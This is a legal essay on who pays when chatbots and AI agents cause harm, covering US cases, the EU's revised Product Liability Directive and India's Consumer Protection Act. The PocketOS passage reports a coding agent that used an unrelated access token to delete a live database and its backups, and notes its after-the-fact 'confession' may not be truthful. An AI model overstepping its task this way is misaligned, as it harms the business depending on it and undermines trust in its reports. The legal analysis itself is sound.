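Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, argued in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) for treating defamation by a chatbot as a product liability problem. A court can ask whether the company could have designed the model more safely, even though it makes little sense to ask what a publisher knew about a sentence that nobody wrote. Volokh's proposal in *Large Libel Models?*, published the same year, is narrower. He would keep defamation law but let private claimants argue that a company designed its model negligently, for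 instance by leaving out an automatic check that quotations are real. He would also hold a company liable if it knew about a particular falsehood and did not take reasonable steps to block it.

Brown's approach would require courts to treat information as a product, which the *Winter* court refused to do, and to compensate a kind of harm that product liability has not normally covered.

Brown's proposal also faces a constitutional objection. *Gertz* rules out defamation liability without fault, so a claimant could not use strict product liability. A public figure also could not easily avoid the actual-malice rule by relabeling the claim. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a preacher who had sued a magazine for emotional distress over a parody. These limits leave Brown's proposal fairly close to Volokh's. Negligent design would still have given Walters a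 more promising argument than the one he made, because he could have proposed a particular safeguard and called an expert to defend it.

A safeguard can also suppress true statements. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking his name prevents that false claim, but also prevents accurate answers about him and every other Brian Hood. Checking quotations against their sources would suppress fewer true statements.

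### Wrong advice from a business's chatbot

People can also lose money by believing a false statement about something other than a person. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

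In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over a statement made by its chatbot. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a "remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

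Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, paid because it was selling Moffatt a ticket and the chatbot's statement was about its own fares. It could have checked the chatbot's answers against its policy. Any outside supplier of the software had no dealings with Moffatt. A deployer might recover its loss from such a supplier, but only if their contract allows it.

The decision has limited weight as precedent. It does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a generative model, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

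US courts recognise a similar claim, as an exception to the economic-loss rule, against a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions. An American retailer whose chatbot misstates its refund policy could therefore lose in a similar way. A customer who got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT would find it harder to recover the loss, because OpenAI has no financial interest in the sale and tells users to check ChatGPT's answers.

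### An agent that deletes a database

Contracts matter more when the victim is a business and the output is an action. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a deletion request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

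The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later reported that the company had recovered all the data. The recovery would greatly reduce any damages, though not the cost of the emergency work.

Crane published the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. It is little better as evidence than the admissions Starbuck got from Google's AI, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The record of the commands the agent ran is more reliable.

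If PocketOS sued Cursor, it would first have to deal with Cursor's *Terms of Service*, which make customers assume all the risks of letting the tool run code automatically, including data loss. The terms also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes liability for lost data and caps damages at twelve months' fees, though PocketOS may have had a different contract.

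Suppose a company in PocketOS's position paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month, and lost $300,000. Under those caps it could recover at most $1,200 from Cursor and $6,000 from Railway, and the exclusions might leave it with nothing. Suing in negligence would not help by itself, because both caps cover negligence. California's AB 316 would stop Cursor from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it does not remove a cap that the customer accepted.

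PocketOS might still have a claim against Railway for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Railway's enterprise agreement makes an exception for gross negligence, and California courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that excuses it in advance. PocketOS could point out that Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, while requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support page, that they had lost a volume through the same kind of request on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. By 1 May Railway had extended the delay to those requests, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

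This is good evidence of ordinary carelessness, since Railway was able to add the safeguard within a week. It is weaker evidence of gross negligence, because Railway had documented that such deletions were permanent. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that a token created to manage web addresses could delete data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it and kept no recent backup elsewhere, so a jury might assign it much of the blame.

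PocketOS might do better against Cursor with a claim about its marketing. Crane quotes documentation advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. A contract usually cannot exclude liability for fraud, but PocketOS would have to prove that Cursor knew the statement was false or made it recklessly, and that PocketOS relied on it.

If the rental companies had no contracts with Cursor or Railway, no cap limits their claims, but their losses were purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. The rental companies would face the same objection, and would probably have to claim against PocketOS under whatever terms it had given them.

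## What does the EU's revised Product Liability Directive change?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and keeps its main rule, strict liability for the manufacturers of defective products. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, which removes the argument that software is not a product. AI companies can still make that argument in American courts.

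A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to pass matching national laws, so a claimant in Berlin will sue under a German statute. Under Article 3, that statute cannot be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except on a few points where governments have a choice.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied them yet. Lawyers have to work out the rules' effect on chatbots from the text and from cases under the old directive. The text has binding articles, preceded by numbered explanations called recitals. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override them.

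Suppose that the father who asked a chatbot about paracetamol lives in Germany, that an American company launched the chatbot there in January 2027, and that the model itself introduced the tenfold error that led to his two-year-old's liver failure.

### Is the wrong dose software or information?

Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing, and includes electricity, raw materials and software. Recital 13 says this covers software whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore give the company little protection in Europe. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

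Other services remain outside the Directive, except for "related services", which are digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. Examples are the live traffic data in a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls an oven. A related service counts as a component of the product if the product's manufacturer controls it. If the voice assistant misheard a command and turned the oven on, the oven's manufacturer could be liable.

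Recital 13 also says that information is not "to be considered a product", so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books. This could defeat the father's claim because, although the chatbot is clearly a product, the company can say that he is complaining about information.

The closest precedent is an Austrian case about health advice in a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, the *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column by a "herbal priest" who recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The London barristers' chambers 2TG (2021) reports that she lost in two Austrian courts before the country's Supreme Court asked the EU's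 Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that harmful advice in a printed newspaper does not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The commentary *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* explains that the directive covered movable things but not services, and that the Court considered the advice "unrelated to the printed newspaper". The injured reader could still bring another kind of claim under national law. *Product Liability for Information products?*, in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the Court's arguments.

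The chatbot company can point out that the father's case is almost the same as *Krone*, since in both somebody followed health advice with a wrong number in it. The Court, as quoted by Courthouse News, described advice about "the use of another physical item", which fits paracetamol as well as horseradish. The column would still have been content if the newspaper had published it in its app, even though the app is software. It would be odd to impose strict liability for a sentence when a model writes it but not when a columnist does. The European Parliament and Council also adopted the exclusion for information three years after *Krone*, when chatbots were already popular, and made no exception for them.

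The father can reply that the mistake in the column had nothing to do with the newspaper as an object, since the paper and ink would have been the same if the columnist had written "minutes". The chatbot's mistake came from the model's training and settings, which are part of the software. Also, somebody made and stored the media files and e-books that Recital 13 gives as examples of information, whereas the chatbot's answer did not exist until the program ran.

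Recital 32 also supports the claimant's case. Under it, manufacturers that design a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A chatbot's behaviour consists almost entirely of its outputs, so the recital would hardly apply to chatbots if every output counted as information. The company could answer that the recital would still apply to cars and robots.

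The father's best argument may be that some obvious products do harm only by misinforming people. A blood glucose meter that shows the wrong number injures a diabetic only if she acts on it, yet few people would dismiss the meter's fault as mere information. The recitals also mention a smoke alarm, whose only function is to warn. A chatbot that calculates a child's dose does something similar to the meter.

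A chatbot that discusses the Stoics is not a measuring instrument, so the result may depend on the conversation. American courts drew a similar distinction between air charts and mushroom guides. The father seems to have the stronger argument, but only because he used the chatbot as a measuring instrument. Claims about missing safeguards, such as age checks, should be less affected because they don't depend on treating a particular answer as a product.

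National laws are unlikely to settle the question. Slides by the medical-technology association BVMed (2026) show that Germany's bill covered AI systems but excluded the mere content of digital files, as recital 13 does. A national court will probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice eventually, as the Austrian court did in *Krone*.

Digital manufacturing files, which control machines such as 3D printers, avoid the problem because Article 4 also covers them. If a commercial model designs a bicycle part and the printed part snaps, the design file could itself be a defective product. The problem also doesn't arise when an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, because the agent does the damage by running commands, whether or not anyone reads what it writes.

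### Which losses count?

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and loss of data. The child's liver failure qualifies as personal injury, so the father can sue on the child's behalf for medical costs and other resulting financial losses. Damages for pain and suffering are available only as far as German law allows.

Personal injury under the directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Recital 21 describes this as certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A user who developed psychosis after months of conversation with a chatbot could qualify, but one who was only upset by it could not. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, Lithuania's draft law left out the words "medically recognised". This omission might allow more claims. Whether bereaved parents can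 claim for their own losses depends on national law.

The Directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents: a company that sells one under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's investment tip therefore cannot claim compensation under the Directive. But someone who cannot work because a defective chatbot caused them to develop psychosis can claim lost wages.

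Recital 24 also excludes privacy violations and discrimination, and Article 6 does not list damage to reputation among the harms that can be compensated. A European in Robby Starbuck's position therefore could not use the Directive against Google, but could still sue under national defamation law.

The directive covers the loss of private data but not of data used for work. Recital 22 excludes any data used for professional purposes, "even if not exclusively so", whereas damage to a laptop is covered even if its owner uses it for both private and professional purposes. If an AI agent wiped a freelance photographer's hard drive, she could claim for her holiday pictures, including the cost of restoring them, but not for her clients' wedding photos. She would have no claim for the holiday pictures if she could download them again. PocketOS could not claim at all, because only natural persons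 can claim under the directive.

### What makes a chatbot defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" lets a judge decide that people deserve more safety than experience has taught them to expect. A chatbot's reputation for making mistakes would therefore protect the company from liability less than it would under the American test.

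A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, presentation and reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and recital 31 gives the behaviour of children as an example. Under the same recital, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line telling the father that the chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough to protect the company.

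A court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A chatbot with a memory can treat a user differently after six months, though most chatbots do not retrain themselves on each conversation. The company may also add features or retrain the model. If GPT-4o's safeguards weakened as Scott Winters's conversations went on, a European court could examine how the model behaved after months of use as well as on the first day.

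Article 7 does not set an acceptable error rate for a system whose answers vary. The father would have to show that the public is entitled to expect better than, say, one tenfold overdose in every 1,000 answers about doses. That seems easy to show, but it would be much harder if the rate were one in ten million. The existence of a better product, including a later version of the same one, does not by itself prove a defect.

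Under Recital 30, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This might help later claimants. Every user of a particular model version gets the same model, so they might argue that an earlier claimant had already proved the defect. But the recital mentions this possibility in connection with life-sustaining medical devices, and a court might not accept that people are entitled to expect as much safety from a chatbot.

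### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The father could start with the chat log and the hospital's records. He might then ask for the company's tests of dosing questions, its reports of similar errors and the instructions the model received that day. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence too, such as a claimant's medical history.

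Extensive disclosure is familiar to Americans but a large change in some European countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged the new duty goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents. A company may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. It is less clear whether a judge could order a company to replay the father's conversation 1,000 times, because that would produce new evidence.

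The father must still prove that there was a defect, that his child suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 lets a court presume some of this, but the company can try to disprove what the court presumes.

A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage was caused by an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, so this presumption would have made Gladys Escola's case much easier. The father could argue that a tenfold overdose is just as obvious a malfunction. The company would reply that occasional errors are part of how language models normally work, though that would be an awkward defence for a product that answers medical questions.

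Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. This helps the father because paracetamol overdoses are known to damage the liver. It would help the Raine family less, because suicide has many causes and there are few decided cases about chatbots to show what is typical.

Article 10 also requires the court to presume the defect, causation or both if technical complexity causes a claimant "excessive difficulties" in proving them, even after disclosure. The claimant must still show that whatever the court is to presume is likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as one source of such difficulty and adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that the difficulties are excessive.

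Presuming a fact because it is likely helps claimants in some European countries, where courts normally require a high degree of probability. Suppose a court usually needs to be 90% sure of a fact, and the evidence makes a defect 60% likely. The claimant would normally lose, but would win with the presumption unless the company disproved the defect. In an American court, 60% would be enough without the presumption. The Directive does not define "likely", but a claimant with only a one-in-three chance of being right about causation would probably still lose.

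Jones Day found that Sweden interpreted the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. That is hard to reconcile with recital 48, whose stated aim is to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". A claimant must at least produce evidence that a defect is likely before relying on the rule for difficult cases.

### Updates and other defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer of ordinary goods can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. A bottler, for example, is not liable for a crack that a shopkeeper made. The defence is not available when the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the failure to provide one needed for safety. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates.

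This suits hosted chatbots, which companies change often. If the American company introduced the dosing error with an update in March 2027, it could not defend itself by showing that the January version was safe. It also could not leave a known safety problem uncorrected and argue that the product had met the standards of its release date. Recital 51 does not require companies to provide updates, but they may have to pay for the damage if they don't.

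The development-risk defence is more promising for AI companies. A company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company's own staff knew. Researchers already know that language models get numbers wrong, and the company could have tested its chatbot with common medicines, so the defence would probably fail against the father.

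The defence that a defect could not have been discovered might succeed for a new kind of failure, at least for a while. A company that launched a chatbot in 2024 might have argued that nobody knew safeguards could weaken over long conversations. It could hardly have said so after OpenAI described the problem in August 2025. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, so there is some doubt about which date counts. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow it, a company must keep up with the research for as long as it runs a chatbot.

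The company could also argue that the father should have checked the dose. Article 13 allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. The injured person is a two-year-old, who is not responsible for her father. His mistake seems to count as the act of a third party, which does not reduce what the company owes the child. German law might still let the company recover some of the money from him.

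For the same reason, if a case like Suzanne Adams's arose in the EU, a court would not reduce her family's compensation because her son killed her. This is more generous than California's rule, under which a careless company pays only its own share of some losses. But under the directive, a court could reduce the compensation for a user's own death if it found the user at fault.

Article 15 prevents companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, and governments cannot cap it. If Cursor's agent deleted a consumer's photographs, the company's $100 liability limit would not bind her. A claimant has three years to sue from when she learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

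### Who is liable when several companies build a chatbot?

The father can sue the American developer as the manufacturer. Because the developer is outside the EU, Article 8 also lets him sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. These categories fit physical goods better than online services, because a chatbot accessed online does not pass through customs. If a European subsidiary provides the service to users, it is the obvious candidate for the importer.

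A company that puts its own name on a chatbot counts as a manufacturer even if it licensed the model. The model's developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The victim can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can then dispute who should bear it.

The developer of a component can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions to the developer. Suppose a toy company licenses a model for a talking bear and tells the model never to break character. If the bear stays in character while a child describes hurting herself, the model's developer could blame the toy company. This defence would be weaker if the model often ignored such remarks in other products.

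Whether the Directive covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, depends partly on whether they are supplied commercially. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". This exemption adds little, because Article 4 already limits the Directive to commercial supply, and an open-source licence alone does not protect a company. Under recital 14, the Directive applies when a supplier charges a price or takes users' personal data for most purposes.

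The hardest case is a company that gives away its model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Recital 26 covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, which suggests the company is covered. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively takes the same view of a free tool on a business's website.

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on conversations about mental health and sells it as a companion app. The app tells a user to stop taking his medication, and he has a breakdown. The table shows how the Directive would probably apply to this case.

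| Supplier | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The start-up, which sells the app | Liable as the manufacturer, even for a defect that was already in the weights |
| A university that published the original weights for research | Not liable, because it did not supply them commercially |
| A company that published the original weights to promote its paid services | Probably liable as a component maker if the weights were defective and caused the app's defect |
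| A hobbyist who shares the fine-tuned model with no business purpose | Not liable |
| A shop that resells the app | Liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |

The start-up cannot avoid liability by showing that it never saw the original training data. Under Recital 15, a manufacturer is responsible for open-source software it builds into its product, even when the software's author is exempt. A start-up that relies on a university's free model may therefore be the only party a victim can sue, and it may have little money.

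If a company published the weights, its best defence would be that the fine-tuning caused the defect. An expert could test this by giving the user's messages to both the original and fine-tuned models. If only the fine-tuned model produced the advice to stop his medication, the publisher should win. The publisher also has less control than the operator of a hosted chatbot, because it can release a safer version but cannot install it on the start-up's computers.

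Someone who changes an existing product can also become its manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". Unless safety law sets its own threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and must increase the risk or create a new hazard. The more thoroughly a developer predicts how people might change its model, the fewer of those changes count as substantial. A start-up that turns a general chatbot into a mental health companion could meet both conditions, but it is already a manufacturer if it sells the app under its own name.

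### Chatbots released before 9 December 2026

Article 2 originally applied the revised directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covered those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) fixed this by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

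A larger problem is that the most popular chatbots are already on the market. Products released before the new rules apply stay under the old law, and Januschewsky notes that it was disputed whether that law covered software. Each car is a separate product, so one first sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is from 2020, but a hosted chatbot isn't sold in separate units. A user who signs up in 2027 might argue that she received a new product, but Article 4 defines placing on the market as the first time a product becomes available in the EU.

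An old chatbot can come under the new rules if it is later substantially modified. Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and recital 40 applies this to software updates and to changes from an AI system's continuous learning. Replacing a chatbot's model with a far more capable one would probably qualify, though the company might argue that it had planned the replacement and considered the risks from the beginning. Correcting a spelling mistake in the menu would not qualify.

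A victim could avoid this argument by claiming that the defective product is the model, not the app. A model first released in 2027 is new even if it appears under a name in use since 2022. This approach works less well if a model released in November 2026 receives twenty small updates and injures someone in 2028. Each update might be too small to count as substantial, and the Directive does not explain how to assess them together.

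### How far have the member states got?

The EU's 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and at least four have done so. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, Januschewsky reported. In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

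If a country misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, victims there generally cannot use it to sue a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, but that law may not leave room for a new right to disclosure. A victim might then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws will also differ, although they are supposed to be nearly identical, because the Directive expressly lets states depart from the development-risk defence. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so a Finnish victim could win even if nobody could have discovered the defect. Germany will keep it except for products of genetic engineering, and Hungary will limit it for medicines.

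Other differences may not be lawful. The Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions. Reed Smith points out that the Directive does not expressly allow this. Denmark proposed to keep its own fault-based liability rules for distributors. Jones Day reports that critics in the Netherlands questioned whether the draft protected companies' confidential information well enough.

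### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that depend on fault. Claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, but under certain conditions a court could have presumed that it caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it.

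The proposal would have covered harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination, and would have allowed claims by businesses as well as individuals. A European company in the position of Wolf River Electric, which says it lost customers because of a false AI summary, might have used it, but the benefit would have been modest. An ordinary search summary would probably not have been high-risk, so the company would have had no special right to disclosure, and it could have relied on the presumption only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. It would also have had to show that Google was careless.

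The directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during testing, because Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses incidents in which AI agents caused harm before their commercial release. If an unreleased model broke into a hospital's computers and erased its records, the hospital's claim would also fail because the directive compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used professionally. The hospital's most likely remedy would be a negligence claim under national law.

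Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn rules, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the centrist parties. A Green member argued that nobody calls it innovative when a phone charger explodes in a house. The owner of that house can already sue the charger's maker without proving fault, but the hospital cannot sue the model's developer on the same basis.

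## How would Indian consumer law treat a harmful model output?

*The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2019) gave India its first statutory rules on product liability. The Act also covers poor services, and its definition of a service includes "the purveying of news or other information". Arguing that a chatbot is a service, or that its answers are information, therefore helps an AI company less in India than in the United States or Europe. A stronger defence may be that the user paid nothing, because the Act excludes free services.

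Under the Act, a consumer can bring a product liability action over harm from a defective product or complain of a deficiency in service. A deficiency is a fault or inadequacy in how someone performed a service, whether or not a product was involved. Tribunals called consumer commissions decide both kinds of claim.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The Act defines a product as any article, goods, substance or raw material that has intrinsic value, is capable of delivery and "may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state". A model on a remote server is hard to describe as a gas, liquid or solid. A claimant could reply that the words "may be" do not make physical state a requirement, and that the Act's definition of e-commerce mentions "digital products".

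She could also cite *Tata Consultancy Services v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of India held that packaged software was goods, so the state could charge sales tax on it. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, a 2026 report by Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka for the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, considers the case only persuasive because it interpreted a tax law and the Consumer Protection Act defines goods and products separately. But the Act's definition of a product includes goods, so the separate definitions are not much of an obstacle. A bigger obstacle is that the software in the tax case came on media such as discs, which a customer could take home. An app or an open-weight model that a user downloads fits that description better than a hosted chatbot does.

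Under the Act, a defect is a shortcoming in the quality or standard that a law or contract requires, or that the trader has claimed "in any manner whatsoever". The definition of a deficiency is similar, and expressly includes negligence and the deliberate withholding of relevant information. The Act uses neither the American risk-utility test nor the European test of what people are entitled to expect.

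Menon and colleagues worry that this leaves gaps. They imagine an AI baby monitor that reacts to a reporter's voice on television by nudging the baby to go to another room. They argue that this behaviour might not count as a defect if no law or contract required the maker to prevent it. But they quote the definition of a defect without its last part, which covers the trader's own claims. A company that advertises a monitor as safe for babies has set a standard that the monitor must meet. OpenAI's published rule that ChatGPT must not encourage self-harm could be used against the company in the same way, if a commission regarded the rule as a claim about the product.

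### Manufacturers, service providers and sellers

Sections 82 to 87 contain the rules for product liability actions, with separate grounds for three kinds of defendant.

| Defendant | Grounds of liability |
|---|---|
| Product manufacturer (section 84) | A manufacturing defect, a defective design, a deviation from manufacturing specifications, breach of an express warranty, or inadequate instructions or warnings |
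| Product service provider (section 85) | A faulty or inadequate service, a negligent or other act or omission that caused harm, conscious withholding of information, inadequate instructions or warnings, or breach of a warranty or contract |
| Product seller that is not the manufacturer (section 86) | Substantial control over the product's design, testing or labelling, a modification that was a substantial factor in the harm, breach of the seller's own warranty, a lack of reasonable care, or a manufacturer that the claimant cannot identify or reach through Indian law |

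Menon and colleagues describe manufacturers' liability as strict and the liability of the other two as generally based on fault. The statute draws this distinction less clearly. It expressly rules out a defence of having taken care only for express warranties. Liability for a defective design seems strict because section 84 does not mention carelessness, but the first ground in section 85 does not mention it either. Courts have looked for something like fault before calling a service deficient. In *Ravneet Singh Bagga v. KLM* (1999), the Supreme Court found no deficiency where airline staff had delayed a passenger in good faith while they checked his documents.

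Section 85 applies only to someone who provides a service "in respect of" a product. If a commission decided that a hosted chatbot was purely a service, the claimant could not use the product liability rules. She could still complain of a deficiency, but her case would be harder to prove, because for that kind of complaint the Act provides compensation for loss or injury "due to the negligence of the opposite party".

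The last ground in section 86 could matter for apps that use American models. Suppose a company in Bengaluru sells a health app built on a model whose developer has no presence in India. If a claimant could not enforce an Indian order against the developer, she could sue the Bengaluru company even if it had been careful. If the company had put its own name on the app, it would probably count as a manufacturer anyway.

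The exceptions in section 87 are fairly narrow. Misuse or modification is a defence only for sellers. A manufacturer does not have to warn about a danger that is obvious or commonly known, which might include a chatbot's tendency to make mistakes. It also has a defence to a failure-to-warn claim if the complainant was drunk or had taken a prescription drug without a prescription. It has the same defence if it had warned an employer that bought the product for its workplace, a company that built it into another product, or an expert who had to supervise its use. A developer that told the Bengaluru company about dosing errors could rely on that warning against the app's users. But none of these exceptions for manufacturers would defeat a claim that the model's design was defective, and the Act has no development-risk defence.

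### Distress, lost money and bystanders

In a product liability action, harm includes injury, illness, death and damage to property other than the product, but mental agony counts only when it is "attendant to" personal injury, illness or damage to property. If a chatbot only frightened or humiliated a user, the user would probably recover nothing. A user who developed psychosis would have a better claim, because "illness" is not limited to physical illness.

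A complaint about a deficient service may allow wider compensation. The Act defines injury as harm to a person "in body, mind or property", and Indian consumer law has long compensated distress. In *Spring Meadows Hospital v. Harjol Ahluwalia* (1998), a child suffered permanent brain damage after an unqualified nurse gave him the wrong injection. The Supreme Court upheld an award to the child and a separate award to his parents for their anguish. The parents were consumers because they had hired the hospital, and the child was one because he was the beneficiary of its services. The case arose under an earlier Act, but parents who paid for a teenager's chatbot subscription could make a similar argument today.

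The definition of harm for product liability also excludes commercial and economic loss, so a customer misled by a chatbot about refunds would need to complain of deficient service instead. Commissions may not always distinguish between the two kinds of claim. Menon and colleagues cite a case in which a motorcycle's manufacturer, dealer, showroom and service centre were held jointly liable under the product liability provisions (sections 82 to 86) for "financial and mental hardship".

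The Act's definition of a consumer excludes anyone who uses a service for a commercial purpose, which rules out most businesses. It also excludes most bystanders, because a consumer must have paid, or must be using the goods or benefiting from the service with the approval of someone who did. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, would not have qualified as a consumer.

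### The problem of free chatbots

Many people use chatbots without paying, and the Act's definition of a service excludes "the rendering of any service free of charge". Calling the chatbot a product would not help the claimant, because a consumer of goods must have bought the goods or be using them with the buyer's approval.

The most useful precedent for a free user is *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995). The Supreme Court held that the earlier Act did not cover a hospital that treated everyone free, even if patients paid a token registration fee. But if a hospital charged patients who could afford it and treated poor patients free, the Act protected both groups. The Court reasoned that the paying patients covered the cost of the free treatment, and that the Act should not exclude the people who most needed its protection.

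ChatGPT resembles the second kind of hospital because it has both subscribers and free users. OpenAI could reply that many free users can afford to pay, and that investors rather than subscribers cover the cost of serving them. The first reply seems stronger because the Court was plainly concerned about poverty.

A claimant could also argue that she paid with her personal data. Indian contract law defines consideration broadly enough to include almost anything that one person does at another's request, so allowing a company to train on her conversations might qualify. But the Consumer Protection Act seems to be written for payments in money. The amount the consumer paid determines which commission hears a complaint, and that rule would be hard to apply to data. No Indian court appears to have decided the question. The EU's directive avoids some of this uncertainty because its recitals treat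 software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial.

A pupil whose school buys a subscription is a beneficiary of it, and an airline passenger who asks the airline's chatbot about her ticket is using part of a service she has bought. Promotions are harder to classify. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost ₹399 a month, so someone injured during that year would have been using a paid plan without having paid for it.

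### Does India need a new law?

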